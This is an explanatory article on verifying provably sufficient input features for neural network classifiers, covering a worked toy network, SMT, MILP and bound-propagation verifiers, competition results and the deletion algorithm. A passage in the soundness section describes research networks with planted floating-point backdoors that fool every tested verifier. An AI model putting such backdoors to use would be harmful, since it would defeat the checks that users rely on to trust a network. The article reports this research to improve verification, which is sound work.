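# Provably sufficient input features: explaining neural network decisions with formal verification

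## What a provably sufficient subset of features is

A neural network classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, a table row or a sentence, to one of several classes. It does this through a long calculation with thousands or millions of numerical weights, and reading the weights does not reveal why it classified a particular photograph as a "7". One kind of explanation is a provably sufficient subset of the input's features, which are its individual variables, such as pixels, table columns or words. The subset comes with a mathematical proof that the network will make the same decision as long as those features keep their values, however the other features vary within a stated range.

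Most explanation methods instead give every feature a score for its importance to the decision. The result is called a saliency map, and for images it usually appears as a heat map laid over the picture. Researchers compute the scores from the network's gradients, or from how its output responds to random changes in the input. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, objected that none of these methods guarantees the quality of its explanations. Formal verification, a branch of computer science, can provide guarantees. Its tools, called verifiers, take a network, a region of inputs and a property, and try to prove that the property holds at every point in the region, which testing cannot do when there are infinitely many points. If the property fails somewhere, a verifier can return an input that violates it.

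### A network small enough to check by hand

A network computes a number for each class, called the class score, and picks the class with the highest score. Many networks convert the scores into probabilities in a last step, which Ignatiev and colleagues leave out of the analysis because it never changes which class comes first.

The margin is the score of the chosen class minus the highest score of any other class. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, write the condition for a decision to survive a change of input from x to x′ as

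min over i ≠ c of ( f_c(x′) − f_i(x′) ) > 0

where c is the class the network chose for x, and f_i is the score of class i. The left-hand side is the margin at x′. The decision holds while it is positive.

Here is a complete network with three inputs, x1, x2 and x3, each between 0 and 1, and two classes, A and B:

h = ReLU(x2 + x3 − 1)

score of A = x1 + h

score of B = 0.5

ReLU (rectified linear unit) is the function max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Many real networks apply it at every hidden neuron. Without a nonlinear function like this, a network could only compute a weighted sum of its inputs. In this network, h is zero unless x2 and x3 add up to more than 1.

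At the input (1,1,1), h is 1, so A scores 2 and B scores 0.5. The network chooses A by a margin of 1.5. Which of the three input features is responsible?

### Sufficient subsets

Split the features of the explained input into two groups. Fixed features keep the values they have in that input. Free features may take any value in the perturbation region, which is either their whole range or a small ball around their original values. Call the explained input x, the perturbation region R and the set of fixed features S. Then S is sufficient if

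for all z in R: if z_i = x_i for every i in S, then f_c(z) − max over k ≠ c of f_k(z) > 0.

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) uses the same definition, apart from notation and the strict inequality that rules out ties. The decision must stay the same for all allowed changes to the free features, so even a million random changes that leave it intact do not prove that S is sufficient. A single counterexample, an input that agrees with the fixed features but flips the decision, shows that S is not sufficient. Proving sufficiency for a real network takes a verifier, though arithmetic is enough for the small network above.

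When x1 is fixed at 1 and the other two features are free, A's score is at least 1 because h is never negative. The margin is therefore at least 0.5, so {1} is sufficient.

If x2 and x3 are fixed at 1 and x1 is free, h is 1 and A again scores at least 1, so {2,3} is also sufficient.

Fixing x2 alone is not sufficient. With x2 at 1, h equals x3, so A's score is x1 + x3, and both features are free to vary. At (0,1,0), A's score is 0 and B's is 0.5, so the decision changes to B.

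Fixing a feature means holding it at its original value, which can hide how general a decision is. *Logic for Explainable AI* (Darwiche, 2023) describes a decision tree that classifies people by age and body mass index (BMI). For someone aged 42 with a BMI of 28, the only sufficient subset contains both features, so the explanation is no simpler than the input. Yet the tree gives the same answer for everyone aged at least 18 with a BMI of at least 27, and for everyone aged at least 40 with a BMI of at least 25. The paper's "general reasons" capture these ranges, which a sufficient subset of features leaves out.

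### Minimal and minimum subsets

The full set of features is always sufficient, because fixing every feature leaves only the original input, which the network has already put in class c. This explanation is correct but useless, because it only restates that the network gave this output on this input.

Smaller sufficient subsets are more informative because, by definition, their guarantees cover more inputs. In the small network, {1,2,3} covers a single point, {2,3} covers a line segment, and {1} covers a whole square of inputs. In *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021) also favor short explanations because people find them easier to interpret. That is an empirical claim about readers, which a verifier can't check.

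There are two ways to make "small" precise:

- A sufficient subset is minimal if removing any single feature from it destroys sufficiency.
- A sufficient subset is minimum if no sufficient subset has fewer features.

The definition of minimal considers removing only one feature at a time, but this is enough to ensure that a minimal subset contains no smaller sufficient subset. Suppose S is sufficient and T contains S. Any input that agrees with x on all of T also agrees with x on S, so the decision holds and T is sufficient as well. If a minimal subset contained a smaller sufficient subset, we could add features back to the smaller one until only one was missing, and the result would still be sufficient. That last feature could then be removed from the minimal subset, which contradicts the definition.

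This argument relies on the decision holding for all values of the free features. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, also consider a looser definition, which requires only that the decision hold with at least a chosen probability when the free features vary at random. Under that definition, fixing one more feature can lower the probability, so a subset that passes every single-removal test may still contain a smaller sufficient one.

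For the small network, checking all eight subsets is quick. A's score never falls when an input rises, so the worst case always has every free feature at 0.

| Fixed features | Worst input | Margin there | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0,0,0) | −0.5 | no |
| {1} | (1,0,0) | 0.5 | yes |
| {2} | (0,1,0) | −0.5 | no |
| {3} | (0,0,1) | −0.5 | no |
| {1,2} | (1,1,0) | 0.5 | yes |
| {1,3} | (1,0,1) | 0.5 | yes |
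| {2,3} | (0,1,1) | 0.5 | yes |
| {1,2,3} | (1,1,1) | 1.5 | yes |

The subset {1} is minimal because removing its only feature leaves the empty set, which is not sufficient. The subset {2,3} is minimal because neither {2} nor {3} is sufficient alone. The subsets {1,2} and {1,3} are sufficient but not minimal, because {1} is sufficient alone. Only {1} is minimum. Every minimum subset is also minimal, since it would not be the smallest if a feature could be removed. A minimal subset is not always minimum, though, as {2,3} is minimal but has twice as many features as {1}. Boumazouza and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a three-feature example of the same pattern, and Bassan and Katz (2022) illustrate it with a small ReLU network in *Towards Formal XAI*.

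This shortcut does not work for real networks. They have positive and negative weights across many layers, so the worst values for the free features can lie anywhere in the region. The number of subsets also doubles with each extra feature. Each image in MNIST, a standard test set of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels and therefore 2^784 subsets.

The table also shows that one decision can have several minimal subsets, a point that *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) makes right after its definition. *VeriX* (2022) calls the free features "irrelevant", but whether a feature is irrelevant depends on which others are fixed. In the small network, x2 and x3 are irrelevant once x1 is fixed, and x1 is irrelevant once x2 and x3 are fixed. A gradient-based saliency map would not reveal either minimal subset, because it would give all three features the same score at (1,1,1),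 where a slight reduction in any of them lowers the margin by the same amount.

If the decision holds throughout the perturbation region with no features fixed, the empty set is the minimum sufficient subset. This happens in the small network if each feature may move by at most 0.2, because x1 then stays at 0.8 or above, which is enough to keep A ahead. According to *VeriX*, an empty result is a sign that the region is too small to produce a meaningful explanation. At the other extreme, if changing each feature alone can flip the decision, only the full set is sufficient.

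### From Boolean logic to neural networks

The idea predates its use on neural networks. In Boolean logic, where every variable is either true or false, an implicant of a formula is a conjunction of conditions (say, "x is true and y is false") that guarantees the formula is true. A prime implicant is an implicant that loses this guarantee if any condition is removed. The philosopher W. V. Quine studied prime implicants in the 1950s to simplify formulas. If the small network's inputs can only be 0 or 1, the network chooses A exactly when x1 is 1, or x2 and x3 are both 1. The prime implicants of that rule are "x1" and "x2 and x3", which correspond to the two minimal subsets at (1,1,1).

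Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, used prime implicants to explain individual decisions. Their classifiers were Bayesian networks, which calculate the probability of a class from the features. They compiled each classifier into a decision diagram, a kind of flow chart that gives the same answer as the classifier on every input, and then extracted the explanations from the diagram.

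One of their examples decides university admissions from four yes-or-no features: work experience, first-time application, a passed entrance exam and good grades. An applicant with all four gets in, and that decision has three minimal subsets:

- work experience and good grades
- work experience, first-time application and the exam
- first-time application, the exam and good grades

Another of their classifiers predicts the party of members of the US House of Representatives from 16 votes. For one Republican whom it classified correctly, they found 30 minimal subsets. The two smallest each contained 9 votes.

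A classifier's prime implicants describe it as a whole, so only those that match a given input can explain the decision on that input. Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, illustrate this with another admissions rule. It admits applicants who passed the exam and meet at least one of three other conditions: having applied before, having good grades or having work experience. The rule has three prime implicants for admission, one for each alternative. Greg passed the exam, has applied before and has work experience, but has poor grades, so only the two prime implicants that don't require good grades explain why he got in.

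The small network behaves the same way. At (0,1,0), where the decision is B, neither of the two minimal subsets from (1,1,1) is sufficient. The only minimal subset is {1,3}, because A cannot score above 0 when x1 and x3 are both 0. In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) get the corresponding answer for the same Boolean rule, with the inputs numbered differently.

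Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva extended this work to neural networks in 2018. Compiling a classifier into a diagram can take exponential space, so they encoded the network as constraints and used a solver to check whether the fixed features entail the decision. Their networks were tiny, with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. They also trained four networks on the voting data and, for the same Republican, found minimal subsets of 3 to 5 votes, while the subset for the Bayesian network had 9. They suggest that neural networks may generalize better.

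That seems to read too much into the numbers. Each subset is proven sufficient only for its own classifier. If one network's decision rests on three votes and another's on nine, the sizes alone do not show which network has learned more about politics.

Darwiche reproduces an example that makes a similar point. A network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones in 256-pixel images correctly classified one image as a zero, and three white pixels were sufficient for that decision. The network classifies any image with those three pixels white as a zero, including images in which no person would see a zero, so the explanation describes a zero poorly even though it is right about the network.

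Both early lines of work let the free features take any value. A language network represents each word as a list of real numbers, its embedding. If a free word can take any embedding, almost any decision can be changed, and the sufficient subset grows to the whole text. La Malfa and colleagues therefore confined each free word to a bounded neighbourhood of its original embedding, such as a ball of radius ε. The guarantee then covers fewer inputs, and the smallest sufficient subset can still be the whole text. For the film review "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings", this already happened at ε = 0.1.

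### One idea under several names

Shih and colleagues called their explanations "PI-explanations", for prime implicant. Darwiche and Hirth renamed them "sufficient reasons". Ignatiev and various co-authors use the term "abductive explanation", or AXp, after abduction, the search for hypotheses that would explain an observation. La Malfa and colleagues and *VeriX* use "robust explanation". Bassan's 2025 lecture slides, *Formal XAI*, use both "sufficient reason" and "abductive explanation" in one heading.

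These would be harmless synonyms if everyone attached the same size condition to them, but usage varies:

- A sufficient reason is minimal by definition for Darwiche and Hirth. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan and colleagues drop that requirement.
- *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* reserves "AXp" for minimal subsets and calls any other sufficient subset a "weak AXp".
- An "optimal" robust explanation has the lowest total cost for La Malfa and colleagues, whereas in *VeriX* it only has to be minimal.
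- Bassan and Katz use "PI-explanation" for a minimum subset, although the PI-explanations of Shih and colleagues can differ in length for the same decision.

"Sufficient subset" is the safest term, since it implies nothing about size. The words "minimal" and "minimum" can then carry the size condition separately.

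## Checking one subset with a neural network verifier

A verifier tests whether a subset is sufficient by searching for a counterexample. The search starts from a list of constraints that any counterexample would have to satisfy. For the small network with x1 fixed, the list is

x1 = 1, 0 ≤ x2 ≤ 1, 0 ≤ x3 ≤ 1

h = ReLU(x2 + x3 − 1)

score of A = x1 + h

score of B = 0.5

score of A ≤ score of B

The first line describes the subset by giving each fixed feature a single value and each free feature an interval. The next three lines describe the network, and the last one requires the decision to change. If no values satisfy all the lines at once, the answer is UNSAT, for "unsatisfiable", and {1} is sufficient. If some values do, the answer is SAT and those values are a counterexample. Testing a different subset requires changing only the first line.

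With more than two classes, any rival class could outscore the predicted one. Wu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, therefore run one query per rival, up to nine for a digit classifier. They start with the rival that scores highest on the original input, because it is the most likely to win, and stop at the first query that does not return UNSAT. Each query checks whether the rival can score strictly higher, so an exact tie counts as the decision holding.

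Nobody had to invent a new kind of verifier for this. The property that researchers have studied most is local robustness, which means that no input within distance ε of x changes the decision. De Palma and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, treat sufficiency as local robustness restricted to the free features. If F is the set of free features, the region to check is

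all x′ with x′_i = x_i for i outside F, and |x′_i − x_i| ≤ ε for i in F.

When every feature is free, this check is ordinary local robustness verification. Fixing a feature gives the input box zero width in that dimension, so any verifier that accepts a box of inputs can check subsets without modification.

### Exact solving

Every constraint in the list except the ReLU is linear, and linear programming handles linear constraints efficiently. The ReLU consists of two linear pieces. If b is its input and h is its output, the ReLU is either inactive, with b ≤ 0 and h = 0, or active, with b ≥ 0 and h = b.

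Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues introduced in 2017, and its successor Marabou exploit this. They belong to a family of solvers called SMT solvers (for satisfiability modulo theories), which combine logical case analysis with arithmetic. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, describe the procedure:

1. Ignore the ReLU constraints and run Simplex, a standard linear programming algorithm, on the rest. If the linear constraints already contradict each other, the answer is UNSAT.
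2. If Simplex finds values that satisfy them, check whether the values also obey the ReLUs. If they do, they are a counterexample.
3. Otherwise pick a ReLU, create one query for its active case and one for its inactive case, and start again on each.

To test {2,3} in the small network, x2 and x3 are fixed at 1, so b = 1. Suppose the solver's only initial constraint on h is that it lies between 0 and 1. Simplex can then return x1 = 0 and h = 0, which gives A a score of 0. This counterexample is spurious, because the real network would compute h = 1. Splitting the ReLU into its two cases eliminates it. The inactive case requires b ≤ 0, which is impossible. In the active case h is 1, so A scores at least 1 and beats B. Both cases are UNSAT, which proves that {2,3} is sufficient. Marabou also tightens the bounds on its variables as it runs, and in this example b = 1 would rule out the inactive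 case before any split.

Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) puts the two cases into the constraints by giving each ReLU an extra variable z that must be 0 or 1. If b lies between −1 and 1, as it does when x2 and x3 are free, the constraints are

h ≥ 0, h ≥ b, h ≤ z, h ≤ b + 1 − z.

Setting z = 0 forces h to be 0, and setting z = 1 forces h to equal b. A general-purpose solver can then minimize the margin over the features and z together. According to *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025), some tools first run a method that needs less computation to reduce the number of these integer variables. A ReLU that stays active or inactive over the whole region does not need an integer variable.

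Exact solvers scale poorly to larger networks. Boumazouza and colleagues add that Marabou runs only on CPUs, while recent benchmarks show that large networks need GPUs.

### Bound propagation

A positive lower bound on the margin is enough to prove sufficiency, so the verifier does not need to find the exact minimum. Bound propagation calculates a lower bound in one pass through the network.

The simplest version, interval bound propagation, tracks a lower and an upper limit for every neuron. With {1} fixed, x2 and x3 lie in [0, 1], so b lies in [−1, 1], h in [0, 1] and A's score in [1, 2]. The margin is at least 0.5, which proves the subset sufficient.

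Intervals become loose when neurons share inputs. Suppose one neuron computes x2 and another computes x2 + 0.2. The second always exceeds the first by 0.2, but their intervals are [0, 1] and [0.2, 1.2], and from these alone the difference could be as low as −0.8. In a deep network, this imprecision accumulates from layer to layer.

CROWN avoids this particular loss by keeping each bound as a linear function of the input features, so that the two copies of x2 cancel. To do this it needs straight lines that enclose the ReLU. If b can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, then

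α b ≤ h ≤ u (b − l) / (u − l)

for any slope α between 0 and 1. CROWN uses the lower line where a neuron raises the margin and the upper line where it reduces it. The result is one linear function that never exceeds the margin. Its minimum over a box is easy to find, because each free feature can simply go to whichever end of its interval makes the function smaller.

With {1} fixed, the margin of the small network is 0.5 + h. Choosing α = 1 gives h ≥ x2 + x3 − 1, and so

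margin ≥ x2 + x3 − 0.5.

The right-hand side falls to −0.5 when x2 and x3 are both 0, so the query stays undecided, and this choice of line does worse than plain intervals. The true margin at that point is 0.5, so the negative bound is not evidence of a counterexample. Choosing α = 0 gives h ≥ 0 and a margin of at least 0.5, which completes the proof.

The verifier α,β-CROWN won the latest annual competition for such tools (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Its α-CROWN step improves the bounds by adjusting the slopes with gradient ascent. In the small network the guaranteed margin is 0.5 − α, so the search would push α towards 0. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so stopping the search early can leave the bound looser than necessary but still correct.

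### Branch-and-bound

Branch-and-bound combines bounds that take little compute with case splitting. De Palma and Urban describe the basic loop, in which the verifier keeps a list of unresolved subproblems, initially just the original query. It looks for a counterexample and stops if it finds one. Otherwise it calculates a lower bound on the margin for a subproblem. If the bound is positive, the verifier removes that subproblem from the list. If not, it splits the subproblem in two. When the list is empty, the verifier has proved the property.

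A split can divide a free feature's interval or separate the two cases of a ReLU. De Palma and Urban use ReLU splits because they work better when there are many input features. Only unstable ReLUs, whose input can be positive or negative within the region, are worth splitting.

The bound h ≥ x2 + x3 − 1 left the query for {1} undecided, but splitting the query into two cases proves that {1} is sufficient. In the inactive case, h is exactly 0, so the margin is 0.5. In the active case, h is exactly x2 + x3 − 1, which must be at least 0, so the margin is at least 0.5. The bound h ≥ 0 was enough to prove sufficiency without a split.

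There is a catch in the active case. Plain bound propagation would minimize x2 + x3 − 0.5 over the whole box, including the corner where both features are 0, even though that corner belongs to the inactive case. It would return −0.5 again. As *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains, bound propagation treats neurons independently and cannot carry the split constraint along. A method called β-CROWN subtracts a multiple of the constrained quantity:

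margin ≥ (x2 + x3 − 0.5) − β (x2 + x3 − 1), with β ≥ 0.

In the active case the subtracted term is never negative, so the bound remains valid. With β = 1 the features cancel, leaving 0.5.

Twenty unstable ReLUs can produce over a million combinations of cases. According to *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026), verifiers recompute their bounds after each split to slow the growth of this tree of cases. They also depend on good choices of what to split. In *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) added to both Marabou and α,β-CROWN a strategy that looks ahead before choosing a split, and solved up to 57% more instances.

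The competition included a deliberately basic tool, SuperSimple, which searches for a counterexample, tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and then stops without splitting. In the main track it proved 544 properties, while α,β-CROWN, which does split, proved 1,982. This gap somewhat overstates the benefit of splitting, because the designers of several benchmarks had removed the instances that CROWN could prove alone. On a benchmark of malware classifiers without that filter, SuperSimple proved 120 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 121.

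### Soundness, completeness and timeouts

A verifier is sound if it reports only true properties as true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. Bound propagation alone is sound but incomplete. Exact solving and branch-and-bound are sound and complete in theory, given unlimited time.

A verifier can also be complete but unsound, as Szász and colleagues point out, if it searches for counterexamples and answers "true" whenever it finds none. One competition entry, SobolBox, does roughly this. It samples and optimizes inputs, then reports a property as proved if the outputs it has found exclude a violation. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound".

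If the verifier is incomplete, a feature that could have been free may stay fixed. The subset is then larger than necessary, but its guarantee still holds. The guarantee becomes false if an unsound verifier frees a feature that can change the decision.

Complete verification is hard in general, however well the verifier is engineered. Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, even when the network's only nonlinear function is ReLU and the property only sets limits on inputs and outputs. Edoardo Manino's benchmark in the competition illustrates why. It encodes logical formulas as small networks. Each clause of a formula contains three true-or-false variables, some of them negated, and each variable becomes a network input between 0 and 1. Half of the network calculates a first output that represents whether the formula is true, and the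 other half makes a second output positive whenever an input is neither 0 nor 1. The formula can be made true exactly when some input makes the first output at least 1 and keeps the second at or below 0. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every such formula quickly, which no known algorithm can do.

This concerns the worst case. Four tools in the 2026 competition solved all 100 of Manino's instances, which had up to 100 variables.

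In practice every query has a time limit, and a complete verifier that reaches it returns no answer. A timeout says nothing about whether the subset is sufficient. Wu and colleagues treat it like a failed proof and keep the feature fixed, which is safe but can leave the final subset larger than a minimal one. (De Palma and Urban instead report such features separately.)

Timeouts are common even on networks trained to make verification easier. Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on six such image classifiers, with 10,000 robustness queries for each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per query. Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 (about 5%) timed out, and the rate on the worst network was 14%. Explaining one decision takes many queries, so even a modest timeout rate can affect a large share of explanations.

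### Networks that current verifiers can handle

The main track of the 2026 competition had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 instances (94%), meaning that it either proved the property or found a valid counterexample. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on some of the benchmarks.

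| Benchmark | Type of network | Parameters | Input features | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | fully connected | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| safeNLP (sentence classification) | fully connected | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| CORA (small images) | fully connected | 0.6–1.1 million | 784–3,072 | 152 of 180 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | residual | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
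| TinyImageNet (photographs) | residual | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| ViT (photographs) | vision transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic signs | binarized convolutional | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 36 of 45 |
| VGGNet-16 (photographs) | convolutional | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

A network's size doesn't reliably predict how hard it is to verify. The largest network in the table, VGGNet-16, has a perfect score, and one of the smaller ones has the worst. Some of the VGGNet-16 properties let only one pixel vary, so most of the network's activations barely change. The transformers contain operations that are harder to bound with straight lines than a ReLU. Their designers had already cut them down to two or three layers and replaced one standard component, and each pixel could change by only 1/255 of its range. All 36 of the traffic-sign results are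 counterexamples, and no tool proved any property of those networks.

Another benchmark, ReluSplitter, rewrites a network to have more unstable ReLUs while computing exactly the same function. This makes the same property harder to prove.

The difficulty of a query therefore depends on the subset as well as the network. Each additional free feature widens the region, which can make more ReLUs unstable but never fewer, so the small subsets that make the best explanations are the hardest to certify. Explanations also tend to need larger input changes than the competition's image benchmarks allow. For example, De Palma and Urban explain an MNIST decision with ε = 0.25.

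### What the proof rests on

A certificate of sufficiency depends on the verifier's code being correct. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organizers marked as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. Agate gave 955 such answers, many because of a late bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. NeuralSAT gave 94, nnenum 58 and α,β-CROWN one.

These counts probably miss some false proofs. When tools disagree, Ladner and colleagues accept a claimed violation only if it comes with a valid counterexample, so a false proof goes unnoticed if no other tool finds one. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported all 200 properties as proved, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT may have been right, but it received ten penalties on other benchmarks. The designers of the vision transformer benchmark had removed the images for which they could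 find counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers.

SoundnessBench addresses this gap with networks and properties that have built-in counterexamples, which standard attacks have trouble finding. Any proof a verifier reports for one of these properties must therefore be wrong. On the benchmark's 60 instances, NeuralSAT received eight penalties and α,β-CROWN received one.

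A verifier can also supply evidence that another program can check. Anyone can check a SAT answer by running the counterexample through the network. For UNSAT answers, Isac and colleagues extended Marabou to record a proof tree. Each branching point is a ReLU split, and each leaf holds multipliers for the linear equations. Multiplying the equations by these numbers and adding the results produces an obvious contradiction. Farkas' lemma, a classical result about linear inequalities, guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever the linear constraints contradict each other.

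The earlier proof for {2,3} has this form, with one split and two leaves. In the inactive leaf, b must be at most 0, but the equations make it 1. In the active leaf, adding "score of A = x1 + h" to "h = b" gives A a score of x1 + b, which is at least 1, but in a counterexample the score must be at most 0.5. The checker only does arithmetic, without any search.

On the ACAS Xu networks, recording proofs made verification 5.7% slower on average, and checking a proof was usually much faster than solving the original query. Proof size can be a problem for larger networks. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that a proof grows with the number of splits, which can be exponential in the number of neurons.

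The checker must also be correct, but it is a far smaller program. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) argues that verifiers are generally too complex to verify, whereas a checker could be proved correct. Marabou's original checker is part of Marabou. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) works towards a separate checker that uses exact arithmetic. The competition does not yet require proofs for UNSAT answers, though its organizers call this a long-term goal.

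Even a correct proof usually applies to a network that calculates with real numbers. Computers use floating-point numbers, which have limited precision, so the order of operations can change a result. In double precision, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 can come out as 0, while 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 comes out as 1. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) showed that networks a complete verifier had declared robust can have counterexamples despite the proof, because of these numerical errors.

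A verifier can round its bounds outwards to account for its own rounding errors, but this only makes its result sound for the network computed in exact real-number arithmetic. Szász and colleagues distinguish this from soundness for the deployed network, whose additions may run in a different order on different hardware, or even from one run to the next. They built networks with hidden backdoors that change the network's behavior depending on the order or precision of the calculations, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable. More precise arithmetic in the verifier would not help, because it would still analyze the exact-arithmetic network instead of the deployed one.

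They designed their networks to be malicious. In an ordinary network, rounding errors are normally far smaller than 0.5, so a proven margin of at least 0.5 leaves ample room for them, but a margin barely above zero may not. A user who did not train the network has more reason to worry, because whoever supplied it could have planted such a backdoor.

The most direct remedy is to verify the program that actually runs, including every floating-point operation. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) compared eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 tasks of this kind. In its best configuration, the verifier ESBMC answered 162 correctly and none incorrectly, and ran out of time or memory on the other 750. CBMC answered up to 375 correctly, but in that configuration it also reported 69 violations that did not exist.

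## Shrinking the subset until no feature can be dropped

One call to a verifier settles only whether one particular subset is sufficient. To find a small one, a search program calls the verifier repeatedly. The simplest search starts with every feature fixed and tries to free each in turn:

```
S = all features
for each feature i, in the traversal order:
    ask the verifier whether S without i is sufficient
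    if the answer is "proved":
        remove i from S      (i is free from now on)
return S
```

Boumazouza and colleagues trace this deletion algorithm to a 1991 paper by Chinneck and Dravnieks, who were looking for small sets of contradictory constraints in linear programs. The algorithm makes one check per feature, so an MNIST image takes 784 checks. It removes a feature only after proving that the remaining ones are sufficient, so S is sufficient at every step. A user can therefore stop early and still have a valid explanation, though perhaps a large one.

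### Why one pass gives a minimal subset

A second pass cannot drop any feature that the first pass kept because of a counterexample. The algorithm tests the early features while most of the others are still fixed, and many of those others are free by the end, but freeing more features does not rule out a counterexample already found.

A feature that the algorithm keeps cannot become droppable later. Suppose the algorithm keeps feature i because the verifier found a counterexample. Let S be the fixed set at that moment and T the set the algorithm returns. The algorithm never adds features, so T is contained in S. If T without i were sufficient, then S without i would be too, because every superset of a sufficient subset is sufficient. But the counterexample shows that S without i is not sufficient, so i cannot be dropped from T. This holds for every feature in T, so T is minimal.

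The proof uses only one fact about neural networks, that superset property. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) note in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* that the property still holds when the free features may move only a limited distance from their original values.

The proof fails when the verifier times out, because the algorithm then keeps feature i without a counterexample, and T without i may still be sufficient. This leaves only the timed-out features in doubt, since each feature that has a counterexample is still provably necessary in T.

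An incomplete verifier has the same effect on a larger scale. *VeriX* reports the effect of replacing a complete verifier with DeepPoly, a bound propagation method similar to CROWN. On MNIST, the average subset grew from 181 pixels to 331, while the time per explanation fell from 175 seconds to 106. On traffic signs, where the free pixels could change only a tenth as much, the average subset grew from 357 pixels to 385 and the time hardly changed. Bound propagation alone can settle most queries when the region is that small.

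Timeouts are normal for larger networks. According to De Palma and Urban, researchers have computed provably minimal subsets for networks with 20 to 60 ReLUs. For larger networks, they have had to settle for subsets that are sufficient but may not be minimal.

### The order decides which subset comes out

The small network with inputs x1, x2 and x3 has two minimal subsets at (1,1,1), and the deletion algorithm can return either. The table shows the algorithm's steps for two traversal orders.

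| Order | Feature tried | Features still fixed | Worst margin | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | {2,3} | 0.5 | free |
| | 2 | {3} | −0.5 | keep |
| | 3 | {2} | −0.5 | keep |
| 2, 3, 1 | 2 | {1,3} | 0.5 | free |
| | 3 | {1} | 0.5 | free |
| | 1 | none | −0.5 | keep |

The first order returns {2,3} and the second returns {1}. Of the six orders, the two that begin with feature 1 return {2,3}, and the other four return {1}.

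The algorithm can produce any minimal subset if it tries the features in the right order. If it tries the features outside that subset first, it frees them all and then has to keep the rest. Some order therefore leads to a minimum subset, but finding that order is much harder than running the algorithm.

The example also shows why each check has to account for the features already freed. Any one of the three features can be freed if the other two stay fixed, so three separate checks would all succeed. But freeing all three would be a mistake, because the decision changes at (0,0,0). Boumazouza and colleagues make the same point in general, and their method avoids the problem by bounding the combined effect of a group of features.

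### The first computations on neural networks

Ignatiev and colleagues were the first to run this algorithm on neural networks. They encoded each ReLU for a mixed-integer solver in a slightly different way from the one shown earlier. For the hidden neuron of the small network, their constraints would be

x2 + x3 − 1 = h − s, with h ≥ 0 and s ≥ 0

if z = 1 then h ≤ 0

if z = 0 then s ≤ 0.

Here h is the neuron's output and s is the amount by which its input falls below zero. The switch z forces one of them to be zero. Modern solvers accept "if" constraints directly, so this encoding works without known limits on the neuron's input.

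They tested 12 tabular datasets with 9 to 32 features each, including medical records and the congressional votes. The networks were the tiny ones described earlier, and all were at least 92% accurate. On a laptop, the mixed-integer solver took less than a second per explanation on average for every dataset. The authors write that it consistently beat the SMT solver they tried, but their figures show the SMT solver slightly ahead on two of the 12 datasets. The SMT solver's running times were much less predictable. On one set of heart disease records, its slowest explanation took 61 seconds, compared with 0.6 seconds for the mixed-integer solver.

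Minimal subsets contained about 60% of the features on average across the datasets, so the explanations were not especially short. The subsets were smallest for the voting data, at an average of 4.6 votes out of 16. In most datasets, the algorithm could not free any features for some inputs.

Explanations were harder to compute for images. Ignatiev and colleagues trained networks with 15 or 20 hidden neurons to tell two MNIST digits apart, such as 1 and 3. An explanation took 53 seconds to compute on average and contained 64% of the pixels, or about 500. The SMT solvers did not finish any explanation within an hour.

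These images were also an early example of how much the order matters. The program tried to free pixels from the top left corner to the bottom right, so it freed the top of the image and kept the bottom. The result was correct, but it didn't help explain why the network classified the image as a 1 or a 3. Starting with the pixels farthest from the center, or with the dark ones, produced different subsets for the same images. The authors suggest trying several orders and choosing the result that people find easiest to interpret.

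### VeriX: least sensitive features first

*VeriX* describes a system of the same name that runs the deletion algorithm with Marabou as the verifier and allows up to 300 seconds per check. Each free pixel can change by at most ε. For each pixel it keeps in the explanation, the system saves the counterexample, an altered image that shows the user how the decision could change if that pixel were also free.

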